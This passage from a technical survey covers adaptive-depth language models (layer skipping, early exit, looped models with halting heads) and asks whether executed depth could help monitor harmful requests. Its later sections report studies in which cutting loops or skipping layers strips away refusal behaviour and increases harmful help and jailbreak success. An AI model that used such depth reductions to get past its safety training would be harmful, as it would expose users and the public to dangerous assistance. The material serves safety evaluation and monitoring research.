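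Wei and colleagues found that the kind of task had little effect on the pattern in Qwen3 8B, whereas Kaplan found large differences between kinds of request. They used different measures, and an average similarity can stay almost the same even if many more tokens pass a confidence test.

### Routers that skip single layers

A skipping router makes a separate decision at each layer, so a token can skip layer 20 and still go through layer 21. Luo and colleagues' FlexiDepth adds routers to the last 16 layers of the 32-layer Llama 3 8B and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each router is a small network that takes a token's stream and produces a score g between 0 and 1. If g is above a threshold, the token goes through the layer. Otherwise it goes through an adapter, a much smaller feed-forward block trained to make up for the skipped layer.

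FlexiDepth still computes keys and values for tokens that skip a layer, so later tokens can attend to them. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 65.7 to 36.6 percent without these keys and values, and to 0.4 percent without the adapters.

Nothing in ordinary training would teach a router to skip, so Luo and colleagues add a penalty. With G_t for the sum of a token's scores over the 16 routers and T for the number of tokens, training minimises

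loss = prediction loss + α × (1/T) Σ_t G_t²

The table shows how many layers the trained routers used on 100 news paragraphs and 100 lists of five to ten two-digit numbers. The lowest possible value is 16.

| Task | Average layers per token |
|---|---|
| Repeat a list of numbers | 20.09 |
| Copy a paragraph | 21.95 |
| Add the numbers | 22.45 |
| Multiply the numbers | 23.90 |
| Summarise a paragraph | 28.65 |
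| Continue a paragraph | 30.27 |

Within each group, the order fits the idea that harder tasks get more layers. In sums, tokens to the right of an equals sign also got more layers than those to the left. But across groups the order looks wrong. Continuing a news story got six more layers per token than multiplying ten two-digit numbers, even though almost any sensible sentence can continue the story. The product can have 20 digits, and a model is very likely to get it wrong.

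The benchmark results are even harder to explain by difficulty. With the same penalty, the routers skipped 10.4 layers per token on GSM8K and only 2.0 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language. Predictability accounts for these results better, as it did for the gap between arithmetic and explanations in Kaplan's early exits.

Studies of other routers found similar results. In *Learning to Skip for Language Modeling*, Zeng, Du and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer model and its routers together from the start, with a target of using half the layers. When answering trivia questions, the model skipped the most layers on word endings and function words such as "and" and "to", and the fewest on words such as "No" and "Paris". In *AVERT*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the model used more layers per token on average when it was less certain what came next.

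The router in *FiRST* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) chooses layers once, from the prompt, rather than for each token, and uses the same layers for the whole answer. Each request therefore has a single executed depth, which would make requests easier to compare but can't show which tokens needed the layers.

### How the penalty shapes the choice

A router trained with a penalty learns to run a layer when the expected reduction in prediction loss is larger than the increase in the penalty. Suppose running one more layer would reduce a token's prediction loss by 0.02, and α is 0.001, FlexiDepth's usual setting. If the layer raises G from 8 to 9, G² rises by 17 and the penalty by 0.017, so the layer is worth running. If it raises G from 12 to 13, the penalty rises by 0.025, so it isn't. If α were 0.002, the layer wouldn't be worth running in either case, even though the token and the benefit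 are the same.

In Luo and colleagues' tests, FlexiDepth skipped an average of 3.0 layers across six benchmarks with α at 0.0005, 6.3 at 0.001 and 8.3 at 0.002. As α rose, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 68.7 to 65.7 and then to 52.8 percent.

The penalty for using layers can also lead a router to give a very hard token few of them. If the model can't work out a digit however many layers it runs, more layers add to the penalty and bring little gain. This may be one reason why multiplication got fewer layers than continuing a story, although repeated numbers and other routine tokens in the answers could also lower the average.

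In Zheng and colleagues' method, the user sets a target Ω for the average share of layers the model runs per token in each request. Training penalises the gap between Ω and the actual average. The number of layers can vary widely between tokens. In one answer from a 32-layer model with Ω = 0.6, the model ran between 2 and 31 layers per token, with an average of 19.6.

When Zheng and colleagues removed the penalty and trained the routers on prediction alone, still giving them the budget, the model ran at least 99.6 percent of its layers at every budget tested. With the penalty, the routers met low budgets even when this made the answers wrong. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K was 42.5 percent with a budget of 1 and 2.0 percent with a budget of 0.4. For the same text, a token also sometimes went through a layer at a low budget that it skipped at a higher one.

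A router's starting values can shape its choices. *LayerRoute* (Sikdar, 2026) trained routers for a 24-layer Qwen2.5 model ten times, and the same nine middle layers became skippable every time. But Sikdar had initialized the routers at those layers to skip and the others to run. The two groups' average scores barely changed during training, from about 0.27 and 0.73 to 0.273 and 0.727. The agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence of which layers the model can do without.

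At the nine layers, the input changed the router's default decision for 67 to 100 percent of samples, depending on the layer. The default at these layers was to skip, so they must have run for most inputs, which would explain why the model became only 4 percent faster. Sikdar tried to find out what the routers were responding to but couldn't, so nobody could interpret the alarms from a monitor built on such a router. The decisions tracked the length of the text more closely than the kind of task, but the two were too closely linked in this data to separate.

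### Searching for a program of layers

Li and colleagues search for a suitable set of layers by trial and error, and call each sequence they try a program. The search starts from the normal order, skips or repeats blocks of up to four layers, and explores further from the programs that succeed, with a preference for short ones. It found shorter programs for most of the problems that the models already solved.

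The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems that Qwen3 8B solved with different kinds of program.

| Problems | Normal order | Skipping only | Repeating only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | 42.3 | 67.1 | 70.3 | 92.4 |
| Hardest level | 8.6 | 18.7 | 22.5 | 44.2 |

Repeating layers helped more than skipping them at both levels, and accuracy generally rose with the maximum number of layers a program could run. This suggests that some failures come from too little depth. However, raising that limit also gives the search more programs to try. If each of 50 programs had a 2 percent chance of hitting the right answer by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 64 percent.

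The models' lower accuracy on harder problems largely explains why those problems more often needed skipped or repeated layers. Of the problems in the table that the search solved, 54 percent at the easiest level and 81 percent at the hardest needed such changes because the normal layer order had failed on them. In Llama 3.2 3B, the normal order solved about the same fraction of the search's successes at both levels, so the share needing changes was about 55 percent at each. The result is therefore weaker evidence about depth than it seems.

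For use on new problems, Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict a program from the question alone. This network improved the accuracy of a 24-layer Qwen model by 5.7 points at the easiest level and 9.4 points at the hardest. The predicted programs ran an average of 23.30 layers for the easiest problems and 23.76 for the hardest, a difference of less than half a layer. Nearly all of the reduction in layers disappeared when there was no answer to check against.

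### Three depths for the same input

Early exit, routers and program search can give different depths for the same input, and none of these depths necessarily matches the depth the unmodified model uses.

| Depth | How to measure it | What affects it besides the input |
|---|---|---|
| The least that would have sufficed | search for the shortest program that gives the known answer | luck, and which changes the search allows |
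| What a router or exit rule chose | log the layers run | the penalty, budget, threshold and starting values |
| What the unmodified model uses | change its layers or states and observe the output | the kind of change, and how later layers react to it |

Suppose a search finds that a 32-layer model can solve a problem with 20 layers. A router trained with a small penalty on the number of layers might run 28 for the same problem, and one trained with a large penalty might run 18 and get it wrong. Neither router's choice shows which layers matter in the original model. The original model may rely on layer 25 in its normal run even though the 20-layer version skips it, because the shorter version computes the answer differently.

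Adding a router can also change the model's abilities. Luo and colleagues' version of Llama 3 8B did about as well as the original on their benchmarks. But when Li and colleagues applied FlexiDepth to the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the modified model solved 2.1 percent of the easiest mathematics problems, compared with 51.1 percent for the original. When a model fails this often, we can't tell from the number of layers its router runs how many would have been enough to solve the problems.

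Comparing the number of layers used by different inputs is more useful than looking at the absolute number, provided that the model, penalty and threshold stay the same. If harmful requests then used more layers than harmless ones, the difference would come from the requests, though it could be due to their length, language or predictability rather than their harmfulness.

### Overthinking

Sometimes an early readout gives the right answer and the final layer gives a wrong one. Researchers call this overthinking. It is one argument for early exit, because stopping sooner in these cases could improve accuracy as well as save computation. Examples include the images whose class was clearer at layer 4 than at the output, and the family stories for which the right relation could be read from Phi-4-Reasoning's middle layers but not from later ones.

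Counting such cases can overstate the benefit of avoiding overthinking. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly at its last layer, and a readout at layer 20 gets 60 right, including 5 that the last layer gets wrong. The later layers spoil 5 answers but correct 15, so always stopping at layer 20 would lower the score from 70 to 60. A perfect rule for choosing between the two layers would raise it to 75, but it would have to distinguish the 5 spoiled answers from the 15 corrected ones without access to the right answers.

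The count grows further if a question qualifies whenever any layer shows the right answer. If the final answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong, any earlier readout that disagrees with it must be right. With four options, a random readout that disagrees with a wrong final answer is right one time in three. A fair test would fix the exit layer and the rule in advance, then count gains and losses on new questions.

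Li and colleagues' shorter programs corrected 34 percent of the wrong answers. A program that skips or repeats layers produces states that never occur in the normal run, so these corrections don't show overthinking, in which the right answer is present at a middle layer and later layers overwrite it.

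## Looped networks that choose how long to run

Looped models can vary their executed depth by design, because they can apply the same block of layers twice to one token and eight times to another. The number of loops is easy to log for every token. Whether this count would help a monitor depends on what makes the model loop more on some tokens than others.

### One block, many loops

A looped model usually has three parts. A few ordinary layers, the prelude, process each token once. The core, a block of layers that always uses the same weights, then runs up to a maximum number of times. A few final layers, the coda, turn the result into a prediction. With h_t for a token's stream after t loops,

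h_t = core(h_{t−1})

Many designs also feed the prelude's output back in at every loop, which keeps the stream from drifting away from the input.

*Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) uses two models from 2025 to represent the main designs. Ouro loops all its transformer layers. The version with 1.4 billion parameters has 24 layers and runs them up to four times, for up to 96 layers of computation. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, loops only its four core layers, which sit between two prelude layers and two coda layers. With 16 loops it runs 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers.

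A looped model can run for fewer loops than usual only if its training prepared it for this. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) trained two small models on simple stories. During training, one always ran four loops, and the other ran a random number that averaged about four. The usual measure of error is the loss, −ln of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69 nats. The model always trained with four loops had an average loss of 1.97 after four loops, but 6.01 after one and 2.50 after 16. The other model's loss stayed between 1.88 and 1.89 at 4, 8 and 16 loops.

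Extra loops also stop helping at some point. Logan's story model improved up to four loops, its average in training. A larger model, which averaged eight loops in training, improved up to eight and was no better after 32 loops than after eight. These results suggest that the largest useful number of loops depends on training as well as on the text, though two models are too few to establish a rule.

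### Halting heads and exit rules

In 2016, Graves proposed Adaptive Computation Time (ACT), in which a network adds up stopping probabilities until the total is close to 1, then uses a weighted average of the states it has passed through. Training adds a small penalty for each extra step. PonderNet, by Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), instead makes a separate prediction at every step and trains all of them. Wu, Heo and Tan tested versions of both methods in language models in an Apple study, *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026).

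In the PonderNet design, a halting head reads the stream after each loop and computes

λ_t = σ(w · h_t)

where w is a trained vector and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. λ_t is the probability that the token stops after loop t if it is still running. The probability that it stops at exactly loop t is therefore

p_t = λ_t × (1 − λ_1) × (1 − λ_2) × … × (1 − λ_{t−1})

Any probability left over goes to the last loop. The expected number of loops is the average weighted by these probabilities:

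E[N] = Σ_t t · p_t

The head only outputs probabilities, so the model also needs an exit rule. The standard rule stops processing a token at the first loop t where p_1 + … + p_t reaches a threshold, for example 90 percent. The table shows a hypothetical token in a model with at most eight loops.

| Loop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of stopping here | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
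| Running total | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The expected number of loops is 1 × 0.33 + 2 × 0.15 + … + 8 × 0.18 = 3.56. But the probabilities for the first seven loops add up to only 0.82, so a network that stops once the running total reaches 90 percent runs all eight. With a 50 percent threshold it would stop after three loops, and with a 30 percent threshold after one.

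If a second token has all its probability on loop 4, its expected number of loops is 4, which is higher than the first token's. Yet under a 90 percent rule it runs half as many loops as the first token. A monitor that logged expected loops would therefore rank the two tokens in the opposite order from one that logged actual loops.

### Predicted, realised and batch-paid loops

Wu and colleagues measured how much these numbers differ in practice. They trained looped models from scratch, with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters and at most eight loops, and counted the loops that tokens actually ran. They compared two ways of training the halting head.

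The first method averages the streams from all eight loops, weighted by the stopping probabilities, and scores only the prediction from this mixture. The second scores the prediction after every loop. With L_t for the loss after loop t, it minimises

Σ_t p_t L_t + β · KL(p‖prior)

The prior is a fixed distribution that favours early loops and has a mean of about 3.1 loops. The weight β sets how strongly training pulls the stopping probabilities towards the prior. The first method includes the same term.

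The table shows results for the models with 370 million parameters. A batch here means 32 texts that the model generates at the same time.

| Training | Exit threshold | Predicted loops | Realised loops | Loops a batch pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of all loops | 90% | 3.74 | 7.76 | 8.0 |
| Every loop scored, strong prior | 30% | 4.07 | 2.83 | 4.40 |

With the first method, tokens ran more than twice as many loops as the halting head predicted. The two models used different halting thresholds, so the training method doesn't explain the whole drop from 7.76 to 2.83 loops. A 50 percent threshold would also have stopped the first model's tokens after about three loops, but its predictions would have been much worse. Wu and colleagues measure this in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. At about three loops, the first model was 0.168 bits per byte worse than a model of the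 same size that had no halting head and ran the same number of loops. The second model was 0.022 better than the model without a halting head.

The first model fails because an early exit gives the coda a kind of input it was not trained on. When Wu and colleagues ran all eight loops but gave the coda the last stream instead of the mixture, the loss of the mixture-trained models rose by 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte. For comparison, the gap in loss between their smallest and largest models was 0.24.

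Scoring every loop doesn't solve the problem without a strong prior. If the head gives loop 1 a probability of 0.01, the loss after loop 1 gets only 1 percent of the total weight, so training barely improves that prediction. Training then doesn't push the head to stop there more often. With β at 0.01, tokens in the 370-million-parameter model ran more than six loops even under a 5 percent threshold. Raising β to 0.1 made the early loops usable.

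A batch runs for more loops than its average token does because each pass continues until the last of its 32 tokens has stopped. If 31 tokens stop after two loops and one stops after seven, the average is about 2.2 loops, but the pass runs for seven. In the 370-million-parameter model, this reduced the speed-up over running eight loops from about 2.3 times to 1.6 times. It also removed most of the model's lead over the headless model, which does better when it runs 4.4 loops instead of 2.8.

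Batching also makes executed depth harder to interpret. In these batches, a stopped token keeps running with the others so that later tokens can attend to it, but the model uses its prediction from the loop where it stopped. A monitor should therefore log the stopping loop instead of the running time, which partly depends on other people's requests. Schwethelm and colleagues avoid most of the waiting by giving a stopped token's place to a token from another text. They can do this because every loop uses the same weights. At the thresholds they selected, Ouro generated text 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as with all four loops.

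Training can also make the number of loops the same for nearly every token. Wu and colleagues trained ACT heads with seven different penalties for running longer. With the two smallest penalties, nearly all tokens ran eight loops. With the three largest, every token stopped after the first loop, except under the strictest exit threshold. The number of loops varied much only with the two penalties in between. Raising β to 1 in the every-loop method had a similar effect, so the number of loops no longer carried any information about the text.

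### Which tokens get the loops

When the number of loops varies, it could track difficulty (the number of reasoning steps), uncertainty (how hard the next token is to predict) or usefulness (how much the extra loops improve the prediction). Suppose one sentence continues with a stranger's surname and another with the last digit of a sum. Enough loops may make the digit certain, but no number of them makes the surname predictable. If the surname gets more loops than the digit, the number of loops tracks uncertainty.

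Wu and colleagues tested this by sorting tokens into five equal groups according to their loss after all eight loops. The table shows the results for the 370-million-parameter model that scored every loop, under the 30 percent threshold.

| Tokens by final loss | Average loops run | Fall in loss from loop 1 to loop 8 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 2.06 | 0.01 |
| Second | 2.69 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 3.06 | 0.28 |
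| Fourth | 3.11 | 0.20 |
| Highest fifth | 3.21 | 0.09 |

Across the three model sizes tested, the number of loops a token ran was more closely related to uncertainty than to the benefit from extra depth. The rank correlation between a token's loops and its final loss was 0.48 to 0.56, while the correlation between its loops and the benefit from depth was only 0.21 to 0.23. Tokens with the highest loss ran the most loops, but those in the middle loss group gained about three times as much from extra depth. Rare tokens also ran slightly longer than frequent ones.

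Matching loop counts to tokens still helped somewhat. When Wu and colleagues kept the same loop counts but assigned them to tokens at random, the smallest model's loss rose by 0.008 bits per byte, about two fifths of its advantage over the headless model. But none of these models clearly beat one trained to run about three loops for every token.

Ouro's halting head matches the number of loops to their benefit much better, and tends to stop when further loops would help little. Wu and colleagues examined the version with 2.6 billion parameters under a 5 percent threshold and grouped tokens by the loop where they stopped. For tokens that stopped after two loops, the second loop had reduced the loss by 1.67 nats on average, and a third would have reduced it by only 0.04. For tokens that stopped after three, the third loop had reduced the loss by 1.56 nats, and a fourth would have reduced it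 by 0.05.

This difference may come from training. Wu and colleagues note that Ouro's developers trained its head in a separate stage, on how much each loop improved the loss. But even in Ouro, longer runs went with higher uncertainty. The average loss was 0.67 nats for tokens that stopped after one loop and 3.94 for tokens that ran all four. A large number of loops could therefore mean that the extra computation helped, that the token was hard to predict, or both.

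### Stopping when the prediction stops changing

A looped model can determine when to stop without a trained head. Huginn has no such head, and Schwethelm and colleagues stop its tokens once the stream changes little from one loop to the next. After each loop, Logan's rule instead computes the KL divergence between the new prediction and the previous one, and stops the token when the divergence falls below a threshold.

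Logan tested the rule on the larger model, which had 57 million parameters and was trained on educational web pages. Its predictions almost stopped changing with enough loops. The average KL divergence between successive predictions fell from 0.39 at loop 2 to 0.0005 at loop 8 and 0.0000085 at loop 16. With a threshold of 0.001, the predictions for 73 percent of tokens were still changing at loop 6, 33 percent at loop 7 and 10 percent at loop 8.

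With an average of five loops per token, the rule gave a loss of 3.192 nats, compared with 3.189 for eight loops on every token. Running every token for five loops gave 3.199, so most of the saving comes from loops 6 to 8 hardly improving this model, and choosing how many loops each token gets adds little. Logan also trained a classifier to predict from the stream whether a token's top prediction would still change, but it needed almost eight loops to match the rule's loss.

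The stopping loop depended on the type of token. Spaces stopped after 3.58 loops on average, numerals after 3.81, punctuation after 4.16 and words after 4.25. In the smaller story model, spaces again stopped first, followed by punctuation and words, but numerals stopped last. Logan attributes the numerals' change in position to the data. The stories contain simple arithmetic that extra loops can help with, whereas many numerals on web pages are isolated figures that the model can't work out.

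The two models also differ in size and in the number of loops they ran in training, so the data may not be the whole explanation. Logan repeated the measurement on four times as much text and got the same order. That makes it unlikely that the order came from a chance choice of test text, but it doesn't separate the effects of data, size and number of loops. The larger model's result also comes from a single training run.

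If Logan's explanation is right, a token can stop early because its prediction has settled, either because the answer is obvious or because further loops can't improve a guess. The trained heads in the Apple study instead gave the most loops to the least predictable tokens. An unguessable numeral could therefore have a low loop count under Logan's rule and a high one under a trained head.

### Adaptive depth on mathematics problems

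Schwethelm and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed depth on GSM8K's grade-school word problems, in the smaller Ouro model and in Huginn. In both models, adaptive depth gave higher accuracy than fixed depth at every average number of loops. Ouro performed well down to an average of about 2.5 of its four loops, and Huginn down to about eight of 16.

This suggests that the extra loops went to tokens where they mattered more for the answer. The comparison has no control that assigns the same loop counts to random tokens, but Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on the larger Ouro with ordinary text. Ouro's head did 0.30 bits per byte better than a random mix of two and three loops with the same average loop count.

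The number of loops that seem necessary also depends on how one measures quality. On ordinary text, the larger Ouro needed about 3.55 loops per token to keep its loss almost unchanged. Loss rises whenever the correct token becomes less probable, even if it still ranks first. The answer to a word problem changes only if the model writes different text.

Schwethelm and colleagues also trained a gate to predict the number of loops from a token's state before the first loop. This gate didn't work well, although another gate could predict an exit one loop ahead with almost no loss of accuracy. The number of loops therefore seems to depend on what happens during the looping, and a monitor couldn't easily replace it with a quick prediction from the input.

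In their speed tests, they recorded the loop at which each token stopped in short instructions, chat replies and summaries of scientific papers. At a given threshold, the distribution differed only modestly between the three. That is discouraging for a monitor, since these texts differ greatly in subject and length.

### Loops by difficulty tier

Unlike the tests on GSM8K, *LEV* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares easy problems with hard ones. It uses models that choose between given options instead of writing text. The researchers built these models on both sizes of Ouro and on Nanbeige4.2-3B, another looped model, and trained them to give a probability for each option after every loop.

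LEV has a separate stopping classifier, which sets the number of loops once for the whole question. After each loop, the classifier predicts whether the current answer already matches the one the model would give after its last loop. It uses simple features such as the top option's probability and how much the probabilities have changed since the previous loop. Song and colleagues set its threshold so that at least 98 percent of the final answers agreed with the model's own full-depth answers, which they could do without knowing the correct answers.

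The table shows the results for the version based on the larger Ouro, on a public benchmark with three difficulty tiers.

| Tier | Questions | Average loops chosen | Accuracy after 1 loop | Accuracy after 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 48 | 1.2 | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| Standard | 72 | 2.4 | 76.4% | 90.3% |
| Hard | 111 | 3.0 | 39.6% | 56.8% |

Hard questions got 2.5 times as many loops as easy ones, even though the classifier had no access to the difficulty tiers. Hard questions also gained the most from extra depth. Between the first loop and the fourth, 29 answers to hard questions changed from wrong to right, and 10 changed from right to wrong. This is the clearest link between executed depth and difficulty in any of these studies, although the tiers don't separate difficulty from uncertainty.

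A second benchmark, built by Song and colleagues, comes closer to separating how hard a problem is from how much extra loops help. Two of its tiers contain the same kinds of generated reasoning problem, such as applying rules or following chains of dependencies, but one tier is harder. The model used more loops on the harder tier, even though extra loops helped less there. On the easier tier, it used 79 percent of its maximum computation, and running all four loops raised accuracy from 42.0 to 71.8 percent. On the harder tier, it used 87 percent, and running all four raised accuracy only from 34.5 to 45.4 percent.

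Stopping question by question also did little for accuracy. On a final test that Song and colleagues ran only once, this model was 0.1 points more accurate than a fixed mix of depths that used the same amount of compute, which is well within the margin of error. The comparison slightly disadvantages the model, because when several questions share a text, it has to process the text for as long as the deepest question requires. The two designs that use less compute, based on the smaller Ouro and on Nanbeige, gained 0.5 and 0.9 points.

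Song and colleagues traced part of the problem to the model's confidence after an early loop. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83, but it separated wrong answers that more loops would correct from other wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.61, which is close to guessing. None of the other signals they tried solved this.

### What the number of loops measures

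Overall, these results suggest that the number of loops is best described as a measure of the model's uncertainty. Hard questions tend to leave a model uncertain, but so do rare words and unfamiliar subjects. LEV used 43 percent of its maximum computation on consumer complaints, which were part of its training data, and 83 percent on a set of general knowledge and reasoning questions that were not. The main exception is Ouro's own halting head, which also tracks usefulness closely.

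The number of loops an input uses also depends on how the model was trained. When Song and colleagues trained the same version of LEV on about four times as many examples, its average computation on the same held-out tests fell from 76 to 63 percent of the maximum. A monitor would therefore need a new baseline after every update to the model.

A fair test on harmful requests would also have to show that the number of loops adds information beyond the output probabilities, which the model already produces. In LEV, replacing the stopping classifier with a single threshold on the top option's probability changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The test would therefore have to compare harmful requests with harmless ones that leave the model similarly uncertain.

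## Whether harmful requests get more computation

A looped model could run longer on harmful requests even if they are no harder than other requests, for instance because refusing and complying compete as continuations. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* and found almost no difference. They used Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a version of the smaller Ouro with extra training in reasoning. With the exit rule at its earliest-stopping setting, the model averaged 2.439 loops on harmful prompts and 2.397 on harmless ones. Running fewer loops did make the model refuse harmful requests much less often, although a probe could still identify them as harmful.

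### How many loops harmful prompts get

The test used 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from three public collections. JailbreakBench supplied 100 of each, matched by topic, so subject matter alone can't separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. XSTest supplied 60 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones that sound dangerous. The other 100 harmful prompts came from AdvBench and had no harmless counterparts.

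The table shows the average number of loops for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. A lower threshold makes the model stop sooner.

| Model | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | +0.028 | +0.058 | +0.016 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | +0.042 | +0.032 | −0.003 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | −0.011 | +0.016 | −0.026 |

The largest of the nine differences is 0.058 loops, and three are negative. For comparison, the version of LEV based on the larger Ouro gave hard questions 1.8 more loops than easy ones.

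These averages don't rule out a difference at a few important tokens. If 5 tokens in a 200-token answer each ran one extra loop, the average would rise by only 0.025 loops per token. Refusals also tend to use stock phrases, which may get few loops because they are easy to predict. This could offset extra loops elsewhere in the answer.

Ouro's exit rule is also a poor guide to when a prediction settles. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) read out predictions after every loop in eight looped models, on data that included harmful and harmless requests. They ran Ouro for six loops instead of its usual four, and its exit rule fired 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the top predicted token had stopped changing.

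### Recognising harm and refusing

To see what the later loops contribute, Azizi and colleagues also ran the models with a fixed number of loops, from one to four. After each loop, they trained a probe on the stream at the last token, using 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts. They then had the models answer all 460 prompts, and a separate judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, real help or neither. The table shows the results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and its accuracy on GSM8K's word problems.

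| Loops | Probe AUROC | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got real help | Word problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.967 | 30.6% | 17.3% | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 0.987 | 70.5% | 6.2% | 20.5% | 69.2% |
| 3 | 0.988 | 85.7% | 7.2% | 5.4% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 0.986 | 87.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 77.5% |

After one loop, the probe separated the prompts nearly as well as after four, but the model refused fewer than a third of the harmful ones. With two loops, the model kept 89 percent of its accuracy on word problems, but it gave real help on more than five times as many of the harmful prompts as it did with four. An operator who halved the loops to save money and tested only the model's math would miss this increase in harmful help.

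Runs with few loops often produce broken text, which the judge can mistake for help, so the safety figures exclude highly repetitive answers. This removed 162 of the 260 answers to harmful prompts at one loop, but only 2 at two loops. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking gives firmer evidence for a single loop, because 96 percent of its answers passed the filter. It gave real help with 3.5 percent of harmful prompts at four loops and 34.4 percent at one. A larger judge model found a rise from 1.9 to 20.4 percent. At two loops the figure was only 5.4 percent, so halving the depth had little effect on this model's safety.

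Azizi and colleagues also measured the tendency to refuse by comparing the probabilities of a complying sentence and a refusal, which required no text generation. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking assigned the higher probability to the complying sentence for 40.5 percent of harmful prompts at four loops and 77 percent at one. The figure barely changed for harmless prompts. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no effect on this test.

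Their main summary measure is the refusal gap:

refusal gap = share of harmful prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

The refusal score is 0 for a model that refuses everything and also for one that refuses nothing. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the score fell from 0.827 at four loops to 0.133 at one, or 16 percent of its original value. The model kept 40 percent of its accuracy on word problems, and the probe kept 96 percent of its performance above chance. In all three models, the probe's performance declined far less than refusal did. The evidence that refusal also declines faster than mathematical ability is weaker, since that difference was statistically clear only in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking.

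Refusal can depend on later loops even when most answer tokens settle in the first, because a small share of late-settling tokens can determine whether a model refuses. Olszowiec and colleagues also found that in six of their eight models, the top choice was already final after the first loop for 76 to 89 percent of answer tokens. But they measured this on answers that the model had written at full depth. If a one-loop model starts its answer with "Here" instead of "Sorry", everything after that word changes too.

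### Equal loops and unequal safety

The average number of loops doesn't determine how safe a model is. With the exit rule at its earliest-stopping setting, the standard Ouro-1.4B ran 1.85 loops on average and had a refusal gap of 0.70, almost the same as the 0.71 it had at four loops. Running exactly two loops for every token gave a gap of only 0.53. These figures include broken answers. Since harmful and harmless prompts got nearly the same number of loops, the exit rule probably helped by giving extra loops to particular tokens or individual prompts. In the other two models, the exit rule did about as well as a fixed number of loops.

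Azizi and colleagues also simulated a rule that uses labels of which prompts are harmful to apply the best pair of depths, one for all harmful prompts and one for all harmless ones. In Ouro-1.4B, its refusal gap was at most 0.11 higher than the gap from giving every prompt the same number of loops. A second simulated rule used the outcomes at every depth to choose the best depth for each prompt, and reached a gap of 0.90 with an average of 1.52 loops. Part of that is luck, because the rule can choose from four attempts at each prompt. Still, a gap this far above the full-depth figure means that the model handled some prompts correctly at a lower depth and wrongly at four loops.

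Studies disagree about whether more loops generally make Ouro safer. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced the model, reported that Ouro's responses to 330 harmful prompts became less harmful as the number of loops rose, even beyond the four used in training. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found a less regular pattern in tests of plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The table shows how often the released models gave a harmful answer.

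| Loops | Ouro-1.4B, plain requests | Ouro-1.4B, jailbreaks | Ouro-2.6B, plain requests | Ouro-2.6B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9% | 29.9% | 41.1% | 48.1% |
| 2 | 39.3% | 48.9% | 21.7% | 70.2% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 61.8% | 29.6% | 72.9% |
| 4 | 24.4% | 61.1% | 28.3% | 71.5% |

Both models were safest against jailbreaks when they ran a single loop. Broken text may explain part of this, because a classifier is unlikely to count an unusable answer as harmful. It doesn't easily explain the rise in harmful answers from two loops to four in the smaller model, since 88 percent of that model's answers in Azizi and colleagues' tests were already fluent at two loops. Extra loops may also make a model better at following the instructions in a jailbreak.

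### Which layers run in an ordinary model

Azizi and colleagues removed layers from two ordinary models for comparison, and these models lost their abilities in a different order. Qwen3-1.7B kept 63 percent of its accuracy on word problems and 89 percent of its refusal gap after losing 2 of its 28 layers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct also lost mathematical ability faster than refusal when they removed one layer. But even these small cuts did a lot of damage, and only 35 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's answers to harmful prompts were still fluent with two layers gone.

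Ordinary models that skip layers can also lose refusal before other abilities, while staying mostly fluent. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) compared the full Llama 3 8B with FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, two versions that skip layers token by token. DiffSkip skips only feed-forward blocks. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, the full model gave unsafe answers 8.33 percent of the time, FlexiDepth 41.67 percent and DiffSkip 31.25 percent. Yet FlexiDepth's accuracy on GSM8K was less than 5 points below the full model's. The order in which abilities decline therefore depends on how one shortens a network, not only on whether it has loops.

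The increase was much smaller on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, where the rates were 0.3, 1.6 and 2.2 percent. DiffSkip's result on WildJailbreak is also hard to interpret, because 92 percent of its answers there became repetitive.

To find the source of the damage, Li and Harris turned off FlexiDepth's layer skipping while it processed the prompt, while it generated the answer, or during both.

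| When the skipped layers ran again | Unsafe answers on WildJailbreak | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 41.67% | 12.0% |
| While reading the prompt | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| While writing the answer | 36.4% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.6% | 7.2% |

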